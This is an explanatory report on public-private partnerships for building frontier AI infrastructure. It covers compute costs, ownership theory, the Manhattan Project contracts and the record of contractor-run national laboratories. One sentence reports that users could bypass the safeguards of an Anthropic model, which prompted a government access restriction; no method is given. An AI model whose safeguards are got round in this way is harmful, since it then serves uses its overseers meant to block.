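# Public-private partnerships for building national frontier AI

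## What governments and companies each bring to an AI buildout

A public-private partnership for frontier AI is a lasting arrangement in which a government and a private party share the tasks, costs, risks or control of building advanced AI at home. "Frontier AI" refers both to the most capable general-purpose models of the day and to the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments want these models for military, economic and political reasons, but mostly leave the training to companies. They endorse private projects, lease land to companies, lend or invest money, buy the output or give companies orders. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China each combine these methods differently. One precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program in which companies and a university helped build the atomic bomb under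 government contract.

### The layers of a buildout

Training and running a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the capacity of specialized chips to do calculations. An AI buildout is the construction of the data centers, power supply and chip capacity that provide this compute. Before training a model, a developer needs land and permission to build, then electricity, then buildings with heavy cooling equipment, and finally the chips. Power is so often the bottleneck that the industry measures data centers in gigawatts (GW). A 1 GW site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes.

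Most of the money goes into computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents a database compiled from satellite images and permits, estimates that a large data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Of that, $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to land, buildings, electrical equipment and labor. Cooling and other overheads also draw power, so a whole site typically needs about 1.3 times as much as its computers do, and costs closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. Announcements often don't specify whether a gigawatt figure covers the whole site or only the computing equipment.

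Chips also lose value faster than buildings. In a later model of a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, Epoch AI put the annual cost at about $8.5 billion. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The risk to anyone who finances or guarantees such a site therefore depends heavily on how long its chips stay useful.

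The upper layers are now mostly private. Epoch AI estimates that companies held 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The capacity of government and university clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI compute by the end of 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 to industry and one to academia, with the rest from collaborations and other bodies.

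Companies that train AI models often own little of the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government's agreement with an AI lab therefore doesn't automatically include the company that owns the chips.

Governments matter most for the physical infrastructure of AI. Public bodies issue building permits, regulate or own the electricity grid, and in some countries own large tracts of suitable land. Acting quickly can help a project more than giving it money. In the model behind the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its total value. Energy prices and tax incentives matter less in the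 model than getting the site running early. Unlike companies, governments can also offer public funds on a national scale, a military customer, and the force of law.

### What counts as a partnership

The World Bank acknowledges in its *PPP Online Reference Guide* that no single definition of public-private partnership is accepted internationally. Its own narrow definition covers long-term contracts, usually lasting 20 to 30 years, under which a private party provides a public asset or service. The private party bears significant risk and management responsibility, and its pay depends on performance. A company that finances, builds and maintains a toll road and earns its revenue from the tolls fits this definition well.

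Few AI deals do. The companies build mainly for their own customers, and the government seldom ties payment to results over decades. They have more in common with the looser partnerships that the World Bank's *What is a PPP* sets aside as too different to cover. Among these are Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines with drug companies, and the federal terrorism insurance program, under which insurers absorb roughly $30 billion of losses before the government pays. The broad definition given at the start takes in such cases. It still leaves out several neighbors:

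- In ordinary procurement the government buys a specified thing and the relationship ends with delivery and payment. A ministry that subscribes to a chatbot is only a customer.
- In regulation the government sets rules for everyone in an industry and puts no assets of its own at stake.
- In nationalization the government takes over the company or the asset, and nobody is left to share with.

In practice, the roles of governments and companies overlap. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls, and says the real dispute is about who holds a model, who has access to it and who may release it. A government can gain much of that authority while the company remains privately owned.

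### What a government can do

Short of taking a company over, governments have seven main ways to act, and most deals combine several.

- Endorse and permit. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a data center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, at the White House, although private investors were to supply the money.
- Lease land. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers.
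- Lend or guarantee. In November 2025 the same department lent $1 billion toward restarting a Pennsylvania reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. A government can also offer a backstop, a promise to pay if the borrower or tenant cannot.
- Co-invest. Chinese government guidance funds, which use state money to draw in other capital, have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000, as Quartz reported from Stanford's index.
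- Buy. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems until the two fell out in early 2026 over Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.
- Hold shares. Washington has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it 5% of the company, as Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recounts.
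- Command. In mid-2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, after reports that users could bypass its safeguards.

Kalash argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless it keeps those roles in separate institutions. The Cairo Review prefers the term "state steering" for China, because the government there can already shape private labs through planning, procurement, model registration and the allocation of compute, and seizing the labs would risk driving out their best engineers.

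### Incomplete contracts and residual control

Who owns the data center matters in a frontier AI project because nobody can write a contract that covers everything the government wants in every situation that might arise. The parties cannot say what a model will be able to do in two years or what running it safely will require. If a complete contract were possible, the government could put the same duties into an employee's job description or a company's contract and get the same result.

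The economics of this problem starts with Grossman and Hart (1986), *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which the parties list in the contract, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants another run. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

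The two sides will probably still agree on the extra run, since both can profit, but the printer can hold out for a larger share. The publisher foresees this and may spend less on the book to begin with. If the publisher bought the press, the printer would have less bargaining power and less reason to invest. Grossman and Hart conclude that every allocation of ownership distorts somebody's effort, so it is sensible to choose the one that does the least harm.

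Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, carried the argument over to public services. In their model a manager runs a facility such as a prison and can put effort into two things. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs: it saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, in ways the contract does not cover. Effort *i* goes into better quality, worth *β(i)* after its extra costs. For society as a whole, each kind of effort should continue until the last dollar of it brings in exactly one dollar of net benefit:

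*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* and *β′(i) = 1*

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's permission and does not suffer the resulting damage, so the owner ignores *b′(e)* and cuts too much, stopping only at *c′(e) = 1*. To earn anything from better quality, the owner must negotiate a new price with the government. In the model the two split the gain equally, so the owner stops at *½β′(i) = 1* and improves quality too little. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change, so the damage affects decisions about cost cuts. But the manager gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can carry out the idea with a replacement, so the manager puts little effort into either kind of change. Private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be better or worse.

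The paper applies its argument mainly to prisons, where one case shows what unmeasured quality can look like. A company called ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention center in New Jersey with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract described the kinds of staff to hire, but loosely enough that ESMOR could employ former warehouse guards. ESMOR also skimped on training, which clearly breached the contract, and told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials on site. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues admit that they had no systematic evidence comparing public and private prisons, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

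### A worked example

The form of payment changes these incentives too. Suppose a government hires a company to build and run a secure data center, and the company expects to spend $900 million and earn a $100 million profit. The contract sets targets for computing capacity and uptime, which are easy to measure, but has no workable standard for how well the staff would detect intruders.

The company could replace its experienced security staff with lower-paid workers. This would save $60 million in wages but cost $20 million to arrange and add $50 million to the government's expected losses from theft, leaving the two sides a combined $10 million worse off. The company could instead redesign the cooling, which would also save $60 million and cost $20 million to arrange, but would harm no one. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays $1,000 million whatever happens. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee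 contract, it repays the company's allowed costs and adds a fee of $100 million.

| Outcome ($ million) | Company's cost | Company's profit, fixed price | Government pays, fixed price | Company's profit, cost-plus | Government pays, cost-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work goes to plan | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cheaper security staff | 860 | 140 | 1,000, plus 50 in expected losses | 100 | 960, plus 50 in expected losses |
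| Better cooling | 860 | 140 | 1,000 | 100 | 960 |
| Costs overrun by 200 | 1,100 | −100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 |

Under the fixed price, the company gains $40 million whether it saves on cooling or on security, so it has no financial reason to prefer the cooling saving, which is harmless. Under cost-plus, it gains nothing from either, so it has no financial reason to skimp on security or to make the cooling cheaper. The government, rather than the company, also pays for any overrun. This may happen even under a fixed price, since a government that cannot do without the site may pay extra to keep the contractor from walking away.

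The US Federal Acquisition Regulation allows contracts ranging from firm-fixed-price, where the contractor takes full responsibility for costs, to cost-plus-fixed-fee, where the government reimburses costs and pays a set fee. According to *Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the second type gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs". Governments use it because companies might otherwise refuse work whose cost nobody can predict. Profit is not always the contractor's motive, as DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar on such terms in the Manhattan Project. Hart and colleagues note that American hospitals long received cost-plus payment and that it proved extremely expensive. Their own model does not cover such contracts because it assumes that no outsider can verify costs, whereas cost-plus works only where the government can audit them.

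### Six questions for any arrangement

The theory gives reasons for both private and public provision of frontier AI. Hart and colleagues favor private suppliers for weapons, where invention matters and the buyer can test performance. They favor public employees for foreign policy, because its aims shift too unpredictably for any contract. They also favor them for the armed forces, because a government can dismiss a general on suspicion but would have to wait for a private army to clearly breach its contract, which might be too late. Frontier models resemble all three. Companies have done nearly all the recent inventing, and a customer can measure speed and uptime. But safety and security are much harder to specify, and the uses keep changing.

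The right division of roles may differ from layer to layer. *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) finds that having the same private party handle construction and operation makes sense when the government can specify the service well but not the building. Computing capacity is close to that case, but a model that advises military planners is not. What should decide ownership is also disputed. *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) argues that ownership should go to whichever party values the benefits more, even if the other is the key investor. On that view, the companies' heavy spending would not by itself entitle them to control a project whose main value was public.

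Legal title is only part of an arrangement. A company that leases a government building and runs it as it likes holds residual control for the length of the lease. Ownership also does not automatically give the owner better information. Grossman and Hart assume that a customer could obtain by contract any audit of an independent supplier that an owner could order of a subsidiary. Understanding an arrangement therefore requires asking six separate questions about it.

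1. Who sets the goal? A government may choose what to build, or put its name to what a company had already planned.
2. Who owns the assets? The land, the chips and the model may have three different owners, each with residual control over one layer.
3. Who can see inside? Fixed-price buyers need to check quality, cost-plus buyers need to check the books, and ESMOR's guards had orders to keep quiet.
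4. Who can stop the work? The power may come from ownership, from a clause in the contract or from a statute, and a landlord or cloud provider may have it as well as the government.
5. Who holds the results? For AI these include the trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the right to use and release it, and the know-how of the people who built it.
6. Who bears the losses? A company can own a data center outright and still lose little when it fails, if the government has guaranteed the loans.

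## The Manhattan Project contracts with DuPont, Union Carbide and the University of California

In the Manhattan Project, the US government set the goal, owned the main sites, took the output and bore nearly all the losses. It lacked people who could design and run new kinds of chemical plants, so it hired them from industry and the universities. This arrangement, in which the state owns a facility and a private or university contractor runs it, is now called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO).

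The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the work in the summer of 1942 through a new organization, the Manhattan District. General Leslie Groves directed the whole project from that September. DuPont made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs.

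### How the Army recruited DuPont

DuPont, a maker of chemicals and explosives, learned about the project in stages. In August and September 1942 it lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago, whose Metallurgical Laboratory was working out how to make plutonium. The Army told the company only that the work had great military importance. In October DuPont agreed to help design a small recovery plant, still without knowing how the product would be made or what it was for. The government, the company and the university recorded this history in a joint statement, the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943), shortly before DuPont signed its full contract.

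DuPont learned the project's purpose in November 1942. Its staff spent three days reviewing the research in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but "no apparent fatal obstacles". When the government asked it to build a full-scale plant, DuPont suggested first comparing plutonium with two other routes to a bomb. Three of its employees then sat on a five-member committee that reviewed all three routes in six days. When the government asked again in December, DuPont repeated that it had no experience in the field, but gave in after the government insisted. According to the memorandum, it signed a letter contract on December 21. Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), a study for the US Energy Department that reproduces parts of the contracts, dates the letter December 1.

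DuPont had several reasons to hesitate. Critics had accused it of profiteering from gunpowder in the First World War, and its president, Walter Carpenter, expected the same accusation again. In recollections quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine and called the possible losses "cataclysmic". The physics was also barely tested. By September 1943 the world's supply of plutonium weighed about four millionths of a pound, and the plant was supposed to make roughly a pound a day.

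Groves persuaded DuPont by appealing to duty. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in 1945, says the company took the job only because the War Department considered it of the utmost importance, and because Groves said that the President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff personally agreed. Groves also told DuPont that no other organization was nearly as well qualified.

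### The one-dollar contract

DuPont insisted on acquiring no patent rights and making no profit, so its cost-plus-fixed-fee contract set the fee at one dollar. The contract covered DuPont's direct costs and a share of its general overheads, and certified public accountants audited the overheads. DuPont had to return any allowance it did not spend.

The full contract, signed in November 1943, estimated that the plant would cost about $329 million to design, build and equip, and about $45 million to operate in its first year. DuPont described these figures as rough because it had calculated them before finishing the designs. It understood that its orders were to put speed, assurance of production and safety ahead of cost.

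It is still unclear how much of its one-dollar fee DuPont kept. Groves wrote in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), that the fee existed for purely legal reasons. He recalled that the government paid the full dollar soon after Japan's surrender, but auditors objected because the contract still had time to run, and the government asked DuPont to return 33 cents, which would have left it with 67. However, *Time* reported in 1950 that the government had paid the dollar only the month before, because the contract had taken so long to wind up. Neither account reproduces a payment record, and Groves does not say whether DuPont returned the 33 cents.

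DuPont gained no patent rights from the project, but it kept its rights to the inventions, secret processes and know-how it brought with it. It gave the government a perpetual, royalty-free license to use them only at Hanford and only for national defense. The government could not transfer the license to a later owner of the plant, and DuPont could still enforce its rights against everyone else.

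The most valuable term was the indemnity, in which the government agreed to protect DuPont against any delay, failure, loss, expense or damage arising from the work, including deaths and injuries, even if DuPont's own employees were at fault. The protection lapsed only if the government could show that bad faith or willful misconduct by a senior corporate officer had directly caused the harm. The contract listed the officers who counted, from the chairman of the board down to the assistant treasurers, so a plant manager's recklessness would not have ended the protection. The government also agreed to defend lawsuits and pay judgments.

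Groves explained that ordinary insurance was impossible because large risks need reinsurance, which would have meant describing the hazards to many firms. Even with full disclosure, no insurer could have estimated how likely an accident was, how far the damage might spread or when injuries would appear. He was thinking of the women who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War and fell ill years later. For smaller claims, the government set up a special fund and put DuPont in control of it so that it would last for many years, though the government had to approve each payment. At DuPont's request, Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, wrote to President Roosevelt setting out the government's responsibility for the unusual hazards. Roosevelt initialed the letter, and DuPont received a copy.

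These terms left DuPont with almost no financial stake in the outcome. Like the cost-plus contractor in the earlier data center example, it gained nothing by skimping, and unlike most contractors it had no meaningful fee to lose. Its remaining incentives to do the work well were its reputation, its sense of duty and the Army's supervision.

The design of the first reactor shows how this could help. The memorandum of September 1943 described a graphite block with about 1,500 tubes for uranium, and warned that by-products of the reaction might "poison" it. DuPont's engineers built the reactor with 2,004 tubes. Since the government was paying, DuPont had no financial reason to leave out the extra tubes, about 500, that the physicists had not asked for. When the reactor started up in September 1944, its power died away within hours because one by-product, xenon, absorbed the neutrons that kept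 the reaction going. The operators overcame this by loading the extra tubes with uranium.

DuPont left the Hanford plant in 1946. The Army notified the company that General Electric would take over by that September, assigned or ended DuPont's subcontracts, and kept some DuPont staff on site to help the new operator. Because the government owned the plant, it could change operators without buying anything back, but it still needed DuPont's staff to pass on what they knew.

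### Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge concentrated it by pumping a uranium gas against thin metal barriers with billions of microscopic holes per square inch. Slightly more of the lighter gas passes through each barrier, so the process has to be repeated thousands of times. The main plant had 2,892 stages in 51 connected buildings, which formed a U with a mile-long perimeter, and it cost more than $500 million.

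The government split the work on K-25 among more companies than at Hanford, where DuPont designed, built and ran the plant. The M. W. Kellogg Company designed K-25 through Kellex, a wholly owned subsidiary it created solely for the project, for security and accounting reasons. The J. A. Jones Construction Company built most of the buildings. A Union Carbide subsidiary, the Carbide and Carbon Chemicals Corporation, ran the plant, which began production in March 1945. According to the Manhattan District's history of K-25, the Army had also put Carbide in charge of Columbia University's diffusion laboratories, which researched the process, in February 1945 by modifying the operating contract.

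Carbide, unlike DuPont, took more than a nominal fee. It received $75,000 a month, which rose to $96,000 when the K-27 extension joined the main plant. A year's fee at the original rate was $900,000, less than 0.2% of what the plant had cost. Carbide had put up none of that money, so the fee paid for management and the loan of its experts. The company stayed at Oak Ridge until 1984.

Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the photographic company Eastman Kodak, ran the Y-12 plant, which separated uranium with huge magnets arranged in ovals known as racetracks. It received $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven racetracks and $4,000 for each one after that. With ten racetracks, the monthly fee would have been $87,000. The company earned more for taking on more equipment, but nothing extra for producing more uranium or lowering costs. Tennessee Eastman left in 1947, and Carbide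 took over Y-12 as well.

No one could have written a reliable performance target for plants without precedent, so the Army relied on watching the work.

### The University of California at Los Alamos

Groves first wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform. Leading physicists refused, so they compromised on a university contract. The University of California was a natural choice because the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, taught at its Berkeley campus and the Army already paid for research there.

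Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973), an edited version of the Army's wartime record, describes an Army officer commanding the post and the University of California serving as "Operating Contractor to administer the technical work". The Army built and guarded the site and ran the town, while the university employed the scientists and bought their equipment. The government repaid the university's costs, and the university made no profit. The government already owned some 46,700 of the roughly 54,000 acres that planners thought they needed.

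The university's officers knew very little about the laboratory they were running. Robert Underhill, secretary and treasurer of the university's governing board, negotiated the contract without knowing that the laboratory would design a bomb. Groves and Oppenheimer directed the work.

DuPont provided the government with an engineering organization, while the University of California mainly served as a civilian employer that scientists would accept. The university held the contract, but someone else made the decisions that the contract left open. It remained the contractor after the war, when the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the project and made contractor-run laboratories permanent.

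### How the Army kept command

Groves set general policy under authority from the President, and two committees, one of scientists and one of senior military and scientific officials, approved the basic decisions. Officers under Groves supervised the contractors closely. At K-25, the officer in charge reported to the head of the Manhattan District. An engineer officer under him administered the design contracts in New York, another administered the research contracts at Columbia University, and other officers oversaw construction and operation at Oak Ridge. Contractors needed the District's approval for subcontracts. In the program that made uranium fuel for the reactors, a contracting officer had to approve any order worth $2,000 or more.

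These officers could change the job as it went along. DuPont planned four reactors for Hanford, but the contracting officer ordered three after the company forecast how quickly different numbers of reactors could produce the plutonium the military wanted. The contract did not need to be renegotiated because DuPont had promised to try to build and run a plant, without guaranteeing a set output. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the government kept residual control.

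An officer could not judge a reactor design alone, so the government had one contractor check another. The University of Chicago supplied DuPont with the science and had to agree to every major technical decision before DuPont acted on it. Neither contractor guaranteed the result. The university disclaimed responsibility for success or safety under plant conditions, and DuPont for its own judgment.

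Government ownership prevented most other ways the government could have lost control. At Hanford it was buying about 220 square miles for the plant and its village, and leasing another 400 square miles around them to keep people out. Only the Corps of Engineers procured the uranium, which it lent to private metal shops while keeping title to all of it, including the scrap. DuPont had to hand over the finished plutonium on the site, and the government took full responsibility for it from then on. The company stated that it did not know whether plutonium would work as a weapon.

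The contracts also set rules about individual workers. No foreigner at DuPont could see the secret drawings without written consent from the Secretary of War. The University of Chicago's subcontract with the William E. Pratt Manufacturing Company, a metal shop in Joliet, Illinois, required the shop to keep anyone the university named as undesirable off the job. The Manhattan District's *MDH B1V13 General Patents* describes the officers and civilians in the District's own Patent Division, which handled inventions, as "exhaustively screened" for loyalty and ability.

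### What nobody outside could check

Groves gave each group only the knowledge it needed for its own part of the work. At Hanford, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, engineers and supervisors were "told what must be done but not why", and construction workers and operators were told nothing about the purpose. The three parties admitted that this secrecy had harmed the speed and quality of the work and would continue to do so. The secrecy also extended to DuPont's board. According to another passage of Groves's memoir on Isegoria, when the directors arrived to consider the contract, they found papers face down on the table and were asked not to look at them.

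DuPont and the University of Chicago hired ordinary private metal shops to press, grind and seal government uranium into short fuel cylinders called slugs, but the shops could not assess the risks of the work. The two contractors often placed orders before anyone could disclose the hazards, and in some cases nobody ever explained them. In one surviving order, DuPont called the uranium "special metal". Doctors from the Metallurgical Laboratory visited the plants, tested the air and arranged examinations, but the shops depended entirely on them and on DuPont to know what was dangerous.

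The university's subcontractors also agreed to legal terms they had not read. Their subcontracts were subject to all the conditions of the university's main contract with the government, which was secret. However, another clause provided that these conditions would not add to the subcontractors' financial obligations, and the main contract's indemnity also covered them.

Some of the contamination came to light decades later. In 1981 surveyors found radioactive anomalies, but no immediate hazard, in two buildings in Toledo, Ohio, where the firm Baker Brothers had machined uranium. The owner of a former shop in Springdale, Pennsylvania, had bought the property from a coat hanger maker in 1967 and apparently did not know about the wartime work. Aerospace Corporation thought it unlikely that the owners of the other sites knew either. It recommended that the government accept authority to clean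 up such places, partly because the original firms had depended on government agents for safety and partly because of the indemnities.

People living near Hanford knew even less. The parties expected that losing cooling water for even a few seconds could cause a "disaster of catastrophic proportions", with a cloud of radioactive smoke so dangerous that everyone in its path would have to evacuate. They planned to store 25 million gallons of radioactive waste for each year of full operation. No town of more than 1,000 people was within 20 miles of a reactor or recovery unit, which reduced the number of people at risk, but the neighbors had no say in whether that distance was enough.

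Congress was little better informed. It voted most of the money without knowing what it was for, and the Army briefed only a handful of its leaders, beginning in 1944. When Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating war contracts asked about Hanford in June 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and Truman agreed. DuPont's contract gave the secretary formal power to limit such inquiries. If another part of the government opened one, the company could cooperate only after the Army had had a chance to warn that body's highest official that secrets were involved. The secretary could then forbid disclosure with a signed order.

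The gaps in the Los Alamos record are permanent, because officials did much of their business orally and destroyed some of the records they had. Edith Truslow, the Army lieutenant who wrote the official account of the site, had to rely partly on the memories of people who were still there in 1946. The auditors had checked the contractors' spending for the government, but no one independent of the project had examined whether the money, the risks or the secrecy were justified.

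### One customer, no civilian market and war powers

The government was the only possible customer for plutonium and enriched uranium, so it could take all the output without bargaining over price or competing with other buyers. DuPont gave up no existing business by working for a fee of one dollar. But if a company that sells AI models to the public handed them over on the same terms, it would be giving away the product it depends on for revenue.

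The Hanford memorandum already mentioned that future peacetime plants might turn the reactors' heat into useful power, but the parties set the idea aside for lack of time and technical information. After the war, the prospect of civilian atomic power affected what a contractor could ask for. General Electric, which wanted a place in the field, agreed to run Hanford while the government paid for a nuclear laboratory near the company's base in Schenectady, New York.

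The contracts also depended on the First War Powers Act of 1941, an emergency law that let the government make contracts without following the usual rules. The Secretary of War invoked it, arguing that DuPont would otherwise be unwilling to take the risks, and the President used the same powers to approve the open-ended indemnity. There was no competitive bidding. The government repeatedly asked DuPont to take part rather than using these powers to force it, and the company agreed only after securing protection from losses.

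DuPont accepted the same terms again in 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked it to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb. DuPont's president, Crawford Greenewalt, told shareholders that the company had not wanted the job and had agreed only after the highest levels of government assured it that the project was vital. Time reported that the government was then pursuing three antitrust suits to break up the DuPont organization.

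## Contractor-run national laboratories and their record

The Energy Department, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, still relies on the wartime arrangement. It uses management-and-operating (M and O) contracts to carry out 90% of its mission, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026). The weapons laboratories and plants answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress created within the department after security scandals at Los Alamos in the late 1990s.

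For decades the department seldom made these contractors compete. Its policy was to seek competing bids only when a better price or better performance looked likely, and the University of California held the Los Alamos contract for 63 years. In a rulemaking notice in the Federal Register (1996), the department set out to delete that policy.

### How an M and O contract works

Under Subpart 17.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a management and operating (M&O) contractor runs a research, production or testing site that the government owns or controls. The work must be long-term, closely related to the agency's mission and largely separate from the contractor's other business. The contractor may guard the site, but it may not set basic government policy or supervise government staff.

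The Secretary of Energy must personally authorize each contract. The department's rule, *970.1706-1 Award, renewal, and extension*, limits the first term to five years and allows options that extend the total to ten. A laboratory contractor that won a competition can also earn extra years for good performance, called "award terms", up to a total of 20 years.

Triad National Security, a partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, holds the current Los Alamos contract. Triad won it in June 2018 in a competition that drew four bids, according to HigherGov, a company that compiles contract data. The contract's potential value over a little more than ten years has since grown from $30.0 billion to $48.3 billion.

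Officials must review every M&O contract at least once every five years, but according to the FAR, the work is so unusual that the government often has little ability to replace the contractor. The FAR therefore directs officials to take extraordinary care before they sign and to secure broad rights to intervene in technical and managerial decisions. These rights let the government keep residual control, much as the Army did at Hanford.

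Each year NNSA writes a plan that sets the contractor's goals and the money attached to them. For fiscal year 2025, NNSA (2024) gave Triad six goals, from nuclear weapons work to leadership. Most of the wording is broad. For example, one objective is research that is "transformative, innovative, leading edge". A few targets are exact, such as running the plutonium facility around the clock four days a week by the end of the year.

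The contractor pays the laboratory's allowable costs from a government-funded account and earns its profit from a fee. Triad received $50.4 million of a possible $52.9 million in fiscal year 2024, according to *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* by Robbins (2024), the NNSA official who decided the amount. About $25.1 million of the fee received was fixed and did not depend on the year's score. Judging by the contract's potential value, the whole fee was roughly 1% of the laboratory's annual spending.

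At the end of the year, officials grade each goal, considering the contractor's own assessment along with audits and inspections. One NNSA official then sets the fee unilaterally. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gave Triad 89% for fiscal year 2025, two points short of the top rating. The following figures apply Triad's scores to the money at risk.

| Goal, fiscal year 2025 | At risk ($ million) | Score | Earned ($ million) |
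|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 9.96 | 90% | 8.96 |
| Global nuclear security | 2.85 | 93% | 2.65 |
| Science and technology | 2.85 | 98% | 2.79 |
| Operations, safety and security | 4.27 | 85% | 3.63 |
| Construction and infrastructure | 4.27 | 75% | 3.20 |
| Leadership | 4.27 | 93% | 3.97 |
| Total | 28.46 | 89% | 25.20 |

NNSA wrote that many high-priority construction projects ran late and over budget, and that Triad showed "a lack of urgency". These problems cost Triad about $1.1 million. NNSA also described a high number of safety incidents across the site, including electrical shocks and radioactive contamination from torn gloves in the sealed boxes where staff handle plutonium. The safety incidents and everything else under the operations goal cost Triad about $640,000.

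Because the government owns the site, a change of contractor replaces only the managing company, and most employees keep their jobs. Except in weapons work, nonprofit operators can usually claim patents on what their staff invent, with a license for the government.

The government also bears most of the liability for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the Energy Department to indemnify its contractors against the public's claims after a nuclear accident, up to an inflation-adjusted limit of more than $10 billion. This protection is broader than DuPont's in one respect: it applies even to willful misconduct by senior managers. In 1988 Congress gave the department power to fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules, but exempted several nonprofit operators, including the University of California at Los Alamos. In 2005 Congress ended that exemption for later contracts and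 capped a nonprofit's fines for a year at its fee for that year.

Auditors check the spending last, often many years later. In March 2026 the inspector general published an audit of $5.87 billion that the contractor Consolidated Nuclear Security had claimed for running two weapons plants, Y-12 in Tennessee and Pantex in Texas. The costs dated from fiscal years 2016 to 2018, according to *Consolidated Nuclear Security, LLC's Statement of Cost Incurred and Claimed* (2026). The auditors questioned $323,923, less than one cent per $100 claimed.

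### Rocky Flats

The federally owned Rocky Flats plant near Denver made pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Rockwell International ran it from 1975. On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell lost the contract within months. In 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten offenses under hazardous waste and clean water laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The grand jurors also wanted to charge individual employees of Rockwell and the Energy Department, but prosecutors refused.

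Most of Rockwell's pay came from an award fee that officials set twice a year, based partly on environmental and safety performance. The department paid Rockwell millions of dollars in these fees during the violations. In 1999 a jury found that Rockwell had made false claims for payment during 18 months of that period, and the court tripled the damages to about $4.2 million. Officials had relied on Rockwell for much of what they knew about the plant, so a dishonest report could raise the company's fee. Some officials also knew about the environmental problems and tolerated them because they wanted the pits.

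Neighbors sued Rockwell and its predecessor, Dow Chemical, in 1990, saying that plutonium from the plant had contaminated their land. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million, about 20 times Rockwell's criminal fine, and the department reimbursed them with taxpayers' money under the Price-Anderson indemnity.

### Los Alamos

Los Alamos had repeated security failures while the University of California ran it. In 2000, two hard drives holding nuclear weapons data went missing from a vault and were later found behind a photocopier. In July 2004, the laboratory's director halted nearly all work after two classified disks seemed to be missing and a laser injured an intern's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had created inventory labels for them by mistake. Estimates of the shutdown's cost range from about $120 million to $370 million.

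The department responded by putting the contract out to competition for the first time and raising the fee from the roughly $8 million a year the university had been earning to as much as $79 million. It hoped industrial companies would bring stricter management. Los Alamos National Security (LANS), a for-profit consortium of the university, Bechtel and two other engineering companies, took over in June 2006.

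That October, police searching a trailer for drugs found classified documents that a subcontractor's employee had taken home from the laboratory. The department proposed fining the university $3 million, because its lapses had done the most to make the theft possible, and LANS $300,000. LANS had been in charge for only four months and could hardly have fixed everything by then, so the episode is weak evidence against the larger fee.

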